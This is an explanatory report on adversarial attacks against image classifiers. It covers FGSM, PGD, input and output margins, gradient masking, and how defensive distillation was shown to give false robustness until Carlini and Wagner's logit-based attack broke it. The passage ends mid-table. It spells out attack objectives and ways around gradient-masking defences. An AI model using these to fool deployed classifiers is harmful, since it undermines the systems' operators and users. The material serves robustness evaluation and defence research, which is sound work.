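# Smoothing outputs and gradients to defend classifiers, and why gradient masking fails

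## Class scores, margins and the gradients attackers follow

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look identical to a person, but a neural network classifies the second, which carries a calculated disturbance, as a yield sign. Attackers usually find such disturbances by using calculus to compute how the model's output responds to each pixel, then changing every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely.

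That method suggests that an attack might fail if the classifier's outputs responded less sharply or gave the attacker no direction to follow. Since defensive distillation appeared in 2015, researchers have proposed a series of defences that smooth a classifier's output scores or shrink the gradients behind them. Several did well in their original tests but failed against other attacks. A smoothing defence can move the inputs that fool the model further from ordinary inputs, which is real protection, or it can leave them where they were and stop the usual method from finding them. Both outcomes can produce the same good score against a single attack. Telling them apart requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

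### Logits, softmax and loss

A classifier takes an input x, for instance a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

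The number T is the temperature, normally 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes dividing the logits by T as a way to get a smoother softmax. For example, three classes with logits 6, 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 at T = 1, and 0.439, 0.294 and 0.266 at T = 10. The probabilities are much flatter at T = 10, but the first class still has the highest, as it would at any positive temperature.

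Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss above is about 0.02 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 10. Training takes the derivative of this loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker turns the procedure round. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the input and adjusts the input to raise it. That derivative is the input gradient. It holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss climbs as that pixel gets brighter. (The term also covers the derivative of a score with respect to the input.)

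At T = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is p − 1 for the correct class and p for any other class, where p is the probability the model gives that class. When the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, all of these derivatives are close to 0, and the input gradient, which the chain rule computes from them, is usually small too. So a very confident model can have a tiny loss gradient even if it is easy to fool.

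### How small a change counts as small

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They used optimisation to search for slightly altered images that a network would misclassify, and found one for every image they tried, on several networks. This contradicted the earlier assumption that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify its near neighbours correctly. Random changes do far less harm than chosen ones. On handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, while the network still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left them hardly readable.

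*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by 1 for a thousand pixels and by 100 for a hundred thousand. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

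"Slightly" needs a definition, and three measures of the change are in wide use:

- The l∞ (l-infinity) distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.
- The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Many tiny changes can still add up to a small l2 distance.
- The l0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is.

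A common l∞ limit for small colour images is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 8 of the 256 brightness levels. None of the three norms tracks human vision very well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person but large in l2. The limit is therefore a convention, but it is useful because it turns "this model is robust" into a claim that others can try to refute.

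### What the attacker has access to

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the exact input gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also include full knowledge of the defence, except for the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time. An attacker with black-box access can send queries and read the outputs, which may be the probabilities of all classes or only the winning label.

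One way to attack without access to the gradient is to estimate it by nudging each pixel value, measuring how much the loss changes, and dividing by the size of the nudge. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, which has 120,000 values, one plain estimate takes 120,001 queries. The method also requires class scores, since the label alone rarely changes after a nudge.

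The other route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on entirely different data. Papernot and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only labels. They queried a remote classifier with synthetic inputs, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and built adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradients they could compute. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. A transfer attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so a defence that works only by damaging those gradients doesn't stop it.

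In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and designs the attack around it. White-box access makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. A stock attack run on an unusual defence with full access to its weights is white-box but not adaptive.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues drew from their linear argument:

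x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. FGSM moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear two-class model, no l∞ attack of the same size can raise the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only close to x, so one long step can overshoot or go in a poor direction.

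Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

The attack takes a small step of size α, applies the projection Π to bring the image back within the limit, and recomputes the gradient at the new point. For an l∞ limit, the projection clips any pixel that has gone past the limit. Many versions start from a random point inside the limit so that the result doesn't depend on one bad starting point.

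Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation as a strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation, finding the allowed change δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. To test how well PGD solves it, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the model trains on the adversarial examples that PGD finds against it. Their evidence for the conjecture came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, none of which had a defence built to flatten its outputs. They also acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated points where the loss is much higher.

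*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that PGD needed a median of three steps with ε = 4/255 to fool a standard, undefended network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Against defended models, PGD needs thousands of steps for some images, and the usual advice is to run at least a thousand. Extra steps don't always help, because with a fixed step size and no randomness during the attack, PGD can get stuck alternating between two points on the edge of the allowed region.

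### Output margin and input margin

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes the use of the word "margin" for several different quantities. Two of them matter here. The output margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. A single run of the model is enough to compute it. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. In this report, "robustness" means the input margin.

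A linear example shows how much the output margin can differ from the distance to the decision boundary. With input x = (1, 1) and weights w = (3, 4), the score is w · x = 3 + 4 = 7. A positive score means class A, the correct one, and a negative score means class B. The score here is the difference between the two logits, so it is also the output margin. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the l2 distance from x to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula as the building block of an attack. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 7/5 = 1.4. The nearest boundary point is (0.16, −0.12), where the score is 0.

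Multiplying w by 100 raises the score to 700 and the length of w to 500, so their ratio is still 1.4. The boundary is the same line, and no point changes class. The table also includes the case where w is divided by 100, and gives the loss gradient for a softmax at T = 1.

| Weights | Score (output margin) | Probability of class A | Length of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary (input margin) |
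|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) | 0.07 | 0.517 | 0.024 | 1.4 |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 0.999 | 0.0046 | 1.4 |
| (300, 400) | 700 | 1, to about 300 decimal places | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰² | 1.4 |

The rows differ in everything an observer might take for a sign of safety, but they are all equally robust. Dividing a finished model's logits by a temperature is the same kind of rescaling and also leaves the boundary in place. The same holds for the other two kinds of limit. In l∞ the distance is 7/(3 + 4) = 1, since lowering both values by 1 lands on (0, 0), and the factor of 100 cancels there too. *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) constrains the scale of the network's internal features because a network trained for wide margins could otherwise increase its margin just by scaling them up.

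No such formula exists for deep networks, and computing the exact input margin is intractable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate it by treating the network as linear around the current point and stepping to the boundary of that linear version. They repeat this until the label flips. On one network for small colour images, their attack needed an average change of 2.3% of the image's length, while FGSM needed 12%. Measuring robustness with FGSM alone would therefore have made that network seem about five times as robust as it was.

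*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) found that input and output margins ranked test images similarly in 30 of 32 adversarially trained models. The study estimated input margins with an attack and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Those 30 models scored between 0.68 and 0.85. The other two scored 0.28 and 0.43, and the one that scored 0.43 was among the most robust models in the set. So a wide output margin is often a fair hint about which images are safer within one adversarially trained model. But making scores larger or further apart doesn't necessarily make a model safer, as the linear example shows.

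### The hope behind smoothing and the gap in it

Smoothing has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose the output margin can change by at most K per unit of distance the input moves. To erase a margin of M, an attacker must then move the input by at least M/K. In the linear example, M is 7 and K is 5, which again gives 1.4. Smaller gradients allow a smaller K, so the attacker must move the input further to erase the same margin.

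The argument depends on the ratio of M to K, so a defence that shrinks the gradients and the margin together gains nothing, as the table's first row shows. The bound on K must also hold across the whole region the attacker may search. A score can be flat at x and for a short way around it, then drop sharply. The gradient at x is then zero, even though an adversarial example lies just past the flat part.

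FGSM and PGD use the gradient near x to search for adversarial examples, and the search can fail if that gradient is zero or misleading. When they find nothing, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the search missed it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish a model with a robust decision boundary from one that is secure only through obscurity. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the highest loss that any allowed change could cause and the loss that the attack achieves.

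This gap is called gradient masking when it arises because the model's gradients no longer help find adversarial examples that still exist. The term goes back to Papernot and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues note that masking can come from removing gradients, making them too small or adding noise to them, and that it can happen by accident. The last row of the table is an example. Neural networks commonly run on 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds a gradient of 10⁻³⁰² to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged, and PGD started from x never moves. The boundary is still 1.4 away, and an attacker who follows the raw score instead of the loss gets the gradient (300, 400), which leads straight to it.

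Masking is also a reason to read published robustness figures with care. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The true figure would count an input only if no change within the limit could fool the model. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and in practice it is out of reach for large models. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 40 of those, the reported robust accuracy is 50%. The true figure can't be higher, because the model already gets 10 images wrong and the attack has found altered versions of 40 more that fool it. It can be lower, because a better attack may fool the model on some of the remaining 50. Robust accuracy measured under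 any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

The bound is looser for some models than for others. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, for models trained to be robust, plain PGD typically comes within 1% of an ensemble of attacks that takes much more compute. The gap was much larger for a defence that cleans each image with a denoising network before classifying it. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested this defence, its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 0%, compared with 75% under the original kind of evaluation, which used transfer attacks.

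## Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2016

Defensive distillation is meant to make a neural network less sensitive to its input by changing only how it is trained, so the network's design stays the same and predictions take no extra computation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of one attack on a digit classifier from 95.89% to 0.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The work had circulated since 2015, and they presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016.

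### Distillation as a way to shrink models

Defensive distillation builds on a method from work on model compression. Averaging the predictions of many models usually improves accuracy, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained one small network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher, which could be a large network or a group of networks. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that such a transfer works, and the 2015 paper added a temperature parameter.

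Class probabilities hold more information than a label does. A handwritten 2 is labeled only "2", but a teacher might give one 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect the cross-entropy loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's logits by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 20, this takes the twentieth root of the ratio between any two probabilities, so for the first image the 3 gets about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 gets a little over a third as much. The student trains on these softened probabilities at the same T, then runs at T = 1 after training.

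On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels alone, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one constant in its score for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to that class on images of other digits.

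(The "distillation defences" debated in 2026, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) and in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), are a different thing: they try to stop outsiders from copying a model by training on its outputs.)

### The procedure

Papernot and colleagues kept the method but gave up the compression. Their student has the same architecture as its teacher, since the aim is resistance to attack and not a smaller network. The steps are:

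1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with its softmax at a high temperature T, for instance 20.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at T, and record the probabilities it gives to all the classes.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, at the same T, using those probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the second network's temperature back to 1 and deploy it.

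Another difference is that defensive distillation trains the teacher at temperature T from the start, while the compression method raises the temperature to T only when the trained teacher produces its soft labels.

The authors preferred distillation to penalising the network's gradients directly because they thought such penalties made training worse and constrained the network only very close to the training images. They defined robustness as the average input margin, which is the smallest change that alters the prediction, averaged over natural inputs. They therefore wanted to move the decision boundary, and they expected that lowering the network's sensitivity would do so.

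### Temperature and the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a classifier is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For ten digits and 784 pixels it has 7,840 entries. To see how T enters them, write the softmax as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / g, where g = Σₗ exp(zₗ/T)

The quotient rule gives the derivative of the probability of class i with respect to pixel j:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = [ g · ∂exp(zᵢ/T)/∂xⱼ − exp(zᵢ/T) · ∂g/∂xⱼ ] / g²

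Every derivative of an exponential on the right brings out a factor of 1/T, because

∂exp(zₗ/T)/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · exp(zₗ/T) · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ

Substituting this and collecting terms gives

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · (exp(zᵢ/T) / g²) · Σₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) · exp(zₗ/T)

and since exp(zₗ/T)/g is just pₗ, this simplifies to

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian. They cited the factor 1/T in the Jacobian and noted that the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them.

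The factor 1/T is correct, but the conclusion fails for confident predictions because the probabilities in the formula also depend on T. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/T times the derivative of the difference between the two logits. For the linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, 4), that difference is 7 and its gradient has length 5. At T = 1, p is 0.999 and the gradient of p has length 0.0046. At T = 10, p drops to 0.668 and p(1 − p) rises from 0.0009 to 0.22, so the gradient of p has length 0.11, about 24 times as much. At T = 100, the length is 0.012, nearly three times its value at T = 1. The gradient is smaller than at T = 1 only when T exceeds about 275.

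The derivation also assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 ends up with different logits from one trained at T = 1, and the formula doesn't limit how large they can grow.

When the temperature returns to T = 1 after training, the factor 1/T disappears. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" expects the low sensitivity to survive because training at a high T would build it into the weights, which changing the temperature doesn't affect. Lowering T afterwards would only sharpen the probabilities without changing the order of the classes. The paper describes this as an intuition that matches its experiments and leaves the formal analysis to future work. Lowering T does preserve the order of the classes, but, like any rescaling of the logits, it also leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so any gain in the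 input margin must already be in the weights.

### The argument from soft labels

The authors also argued that soft labels make for better training. With an ordinary label, training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 and all the others towards 0, even for a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. Papernot and colleagues thought this forced networks into overconfidence. Suppose instead that the teacher gives the image a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. The student's loss on it is then

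−0.6 · log p₇ − 0.4 · log p₁

which is smallest when the student also gives 0.6 and 0.4. The student picks up the likeness between the two digits and fits each training image less tightly, and the authors expected it to behave more sensibly on inputs near the training images as a result.

They supported this with a theorem from learning theory. Under this theorem, a learning rule generalises if it comes close to minimising the loss on its training data and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes its loss on any input. A rule generalises when, with enough data, its expected loss on new inputs from the same source approaches the best achievable. They inferred that distillation is stable, and therefore generalises well, because at a high temperature the teacher's probabilities depend very little on any single training image.

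This is a loose argument, and they conceded that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. They also noted that adversarial examples need not come from the same source as the training data. The theorem is about average performance on inputs from that source, whereas an attacker picks the worst input within reach.

A further difficulty is that the student's loss is lowest when its outputs are identical to the teacher's, so ideal training would reproduce the teacher, including any adversarial examples it has. Papernot and colleagues recognised this and attributed their students' better behaviour to real training being approximate and using finite data. That may be so, but it gives no reason to expect the student's deviations from the teacher to make it more robust, so the case for the defence rests on the experiments.

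### The attack used in the tests

Papernot and colleagues trained one nine-layer network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Without the defence, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 80.95% correctly.

The attack came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), earlier work by several of the same researchers. Unlike FGSM, it changes a few pixels a lot, which keeps the l0 distance small. The attacker first picks a target class, say 7 for an image of a 0. For each pair of pixels, the attack separately sums the derivatives of the target's output (α) and those of all the other outputs (β). If α is positive and β is negative, brightening the pair should raise the target's output and lower the total of the others.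 Among such pairs, the attack picks the one with the largest value of −αβ, sets both pixels to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats.

The attack changes pixels in pairs because few single pixels both raise the target class and lower the others. A pixel with derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes fails because it slightly raises the others. A pixel with derivatives of −0.5 and −6 fails because it lowers the target. The pair qualifies because its summed derivatives are α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the others. Against an undefended digit classifier, the attack reached its target 97.1% of the time, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

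Each run stopped after 112 changed features. For digits, this limit is based on a study in which 184 online participants still named about 90% of the altered digits correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784) had changed. Beyond that point, the figure dropped to 71%. The CIFAR-10 runs used the same limit, although each image has 3,072 colour values, so only 3.6% of them could change.

The original attack chose pixels using the derivatives of the logits, because the softmax produced extreme values that made the choice less accurate. The defence's authors told Carlini and Wagner that they used the softmax probabilities instead when they attacked distilled networks (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). This mattered because the defence is meant to shrink the derivatives of those probabilities.

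### Success rates and accuracy

For each network and temperature, Papernot and colleagues took 100 random test images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targets. The table shows the percentage of targets that the attack reached.

| Training temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
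| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

A rate of 0.45% is about four targets in 900, so the small differences at the bottom of the MNIST column mean little. The fall between T = 2 and T = 20 is far too large to be due to chance.

Distillation at T = 1 gave the digit network almost no protection, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than against the undefended network. Training a second network on the first one's probabilities is therefore not enough, and any protection depends on raising the temperature. This fits the argument from sensitivity, and it also fits the argument from soft labels, because a teacher's labels at T = 1 are hardly soft. As a check, the authors trained a digit network on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class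 and the same small value for every other class, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as a sign that the protection came from the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other.

The curves flatten from about T = 20 on MNIST and about T = 40 on CIFAR-10. The authors attributed this to the probabilities being almost uniform by then, so that raising the temperature can't soften them further. On CIFAR-10, the average highest probability was 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, and the minimum possible with ten classes is 0.1.

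Distillation barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. At T = 20, the digit network scored 99.05%, about half a point less than before, while the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose slightly to 81.39%. Neither network lost more than 1.37 points at any temperature.

### Gradients of 10⁻⁴⁰

To test whether the defence had made the networks smoother, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the derivatives that the attack relies on, for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation and for 172 with distillation at T = 100. The number of images with an average below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908. The researchers described this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and concluded that the network had become smoother around the data.

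Such small numbers suggest another interpretation. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. So for most test images, the attack was choosing pixels by comparing numbers at or beyond the limit of what the format could represent.

The small gradients probably come from the network's high confidence. The average probability of the correct class over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting every misclassified image as 0, rose from 71.85% for distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, so the network gave the correct class an average probability of about 99.6% on the images it classified correctly. When a softmax output is that close to 1, its derivatives are tiny regardless of where the decision boundary lies, as with the scaled-up linear classifier in the previous section.

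Papernot et al. also estimated the input margin itself. They couldn't compute the true smallest change, so for each image they counted the features their attack altered to reach each of the nine other classes, took the lowest count, and averaged these over the test set. Distillation at T = 20 raised the MNIST average from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79%, or from about 12 pixels to 108. On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 50 raised it from 0.39% of the features to 2.56%.

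These figures are only upper bounds on the input margin, so they don't settle whether the defence works. If the attack can't tell which pixels to change, it changes more of them than necessary, and the estimate goes up even if the boundary hasn't moved. The average of 108 is also very close to the cap of 112, so many runs probably ended at the cap without reaching any target.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one attack and that others, including FGSM, might still work. They were less worried about an attacker who knew of the defence. They thought existing attacks were already close to the best possible against any network, and they couldn't see how anyone would adapt them to a distilled one. Their evaluation therefore gave the attacker full access to the network but included no adaptive attack.

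### Malware and FGSM in the summer of 2016

In June 2016, Grosse, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran a test on a very different kind of data in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They trained networks to recognise malicious Android apps from lists of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for access to certain hardware. The attacker could add features but not remove them, and the app had to keep working. Such changes fooled a typical undefended network on about 64% of the malware it had previously caught.

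Distillation helped much less with malware detection than it had with images. The attack still succeeded around 40% of the time, or 38.5% in the defense's best case, and the distilled networks missed noticeably more unaltered malware. Successful attacks added an average of 14 to 16 features, compared with about 15 for an ordinary network. One would expect them to need more if distillation had moved the decision boundary well away from the data. Grosse and colleagues left open whether distillation could be adapted to this kind of data.

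In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 19, 2016), Papernot and McDaniel then filled one of the gaps by testing FGSM. They used the same nine-layer digit network and attacked all 10,000 test images with ε = 0.3, which allows a large change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM fooled the undefended network on 88.03% of the images. The rate fell as the training temperature rose, and was below 1.5% at T = 100.

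FGSM and the earlier attack both follow derivatives computed through the softmax, so this result is not fully independent confirmation, even though FGSM spreads its changes over the whole image and the earlier attack concentrates them on a few pixels. FGSM also ignores the size of the derivatives. A gradient that is 10³⁰ times smaller but keeps all its signs produces the same altered image, so shrinking alone can't explain the result. Either the boundary had moved, or the signs had become useless, for instance because the computer had rounded the derivatives to zero. Papernot and McDaniel did not test which it was, though a transfer attack from an undefended network would have been a simple check.

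That same month, Carlini and Wagner reported that distilled networks were no more resistant to targeted attacks than unprotected ones. A year later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) agreed that attackers could now evade the defence and named gradient masking as one reason.

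## How defensive distillation was broken, 2016 to 2017

Defensive distillation failed because training at a high temperature inflated the network's logits. When the temperature went back to 1, the softmax turned them into probabilities so extreme that the computer rounded most gradients to zero. Carlini and Wagner worked this out in July 2016, and a month later they published an attack that found an adversarial example for every image they tried. By the end of 2017, other researchers had fooled distilled networks without using the networks' gradients.

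### Logits a hundred times larger

Distillation divides the logits by T before computing the loss. A network trained at T = 100 therefore needs logits 100 times as large to get the same probabilities, and the same loss, as a network trained at T = 1. For example, a gap of 5 between the two highest logits would have to become a gap of 500. Training reduces the loss without limiting the size of the logits, so they grow roughly in proportion to T. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

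The finished network makes its predictions at T = 1, without the division. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p)/T times the gradient of the logit gap, so an attack that follows p depends on the factor p(1 − p):

| Logit gap | Temperature at prediction | p(1 − p) | Value in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 500 | 1 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |

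At T = 1, any gap above about 104 also gives zero in this format. The gradient of the gap is 100 times larger in the second network, but multiplying it by zero gives zero. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the first network's gradient exactly.

The two networks in this example classify every image alike and have the same input margin, but only one has useful gradients, as with the rescaled linear classifier in the first section. The same saturation explains the gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the defence's designers had taken as a sign of smoothness. But a real distilled network is not an exact scaled-up copy of an ordinary one, so researchers needed experiments to find out whether distillation had also moved the decision boundary.

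### Why the older attacks found nothing

Carlini and Wagner examined the existing attacks one at a time. The optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013 lowers a cross-entropy loss for a chosen wrong class. On a distilled network, the gradient of this loss was zero, so the method made no progress and stopped. DeepFool failed for the same reason, as did the version of the pixel-pair attack that the defence's designers had run, which uses the softmax probabilities. The optimisation method worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it an objective based on the logits.

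The original pixel-pair attack uses the gradients of the logits, so vanishing softmax gradients can't affect it, but it failed too. Carlini and Wagner said it failed because it treats every change in a logit as equally important, even though raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class with practically no probability. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the pixel because of a class that has no chance of being predicted. They argued that distillation makes this weakness worse by enlarging the logits.

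Enlargement alone can't be the reason, so distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another. If it had only multiplied every logit by 100, the two sums α and β that the attack computes would both have grown 100 times. The product −αβ would have grown 10,000 times for every pair of pixels, and the attack would have picked the same pairs as before.

In the July paper, Carlini and Wagner made a small repair: they divided the logits by T, applied the softmax and took derivatives of the result. They also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β and searched single pixels instead of pairs, which was several hundred times faster. Since the ten probabilities add up to 1, their derivatives add up to zero, so the new rule chooses the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

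At T = 100, this attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, compared with the 0.45% that the defence's designers had reported. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, whereas the designers had estimated that even the easiest target took about 108. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The result removes the evidence that distillation had made networks stronger, though it doesn't show that distillation made them weaker.

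### An attack on the logits

The August paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the repaired attack with a stronger one. It looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network choose a target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second uses the difference between logits to measure how far the target class is below the highest other class. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once the target's logit equals the highest other logit. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which can take any value.

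Inflated logits don't stop this attack. Multiplying them by 100 multiplies f by 100 as well, and a value of c that is 100 times smaller restores the balance. (Later attackers designed losses in which the scale cancels by itself.)

Carlini and Wagner had compared seven versions of f before choosing this one. Even on an ordinary MNIST network, the attack succeeded for only 44% of randomly chosen targets when the same difference was computed from probabilities, but for all of them when it was computed from logits. For one of the rejected objectives, the gradient averaged about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large for the later steps. Ordinary networks therefore have a mild form of the problem that distillation at T = 100 makes extreme.

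They built versions of the attack for the other two distance measures as well. The l0 version runs the l2 attack, identifies the pixel whose change contributes least, restores that pixel for good, and repeats until no adversarial example remains within reach. The l∞ version penalises only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth after every success. All three reached every target on distilled networks. These are the average distances for a randomly chosen target:

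| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
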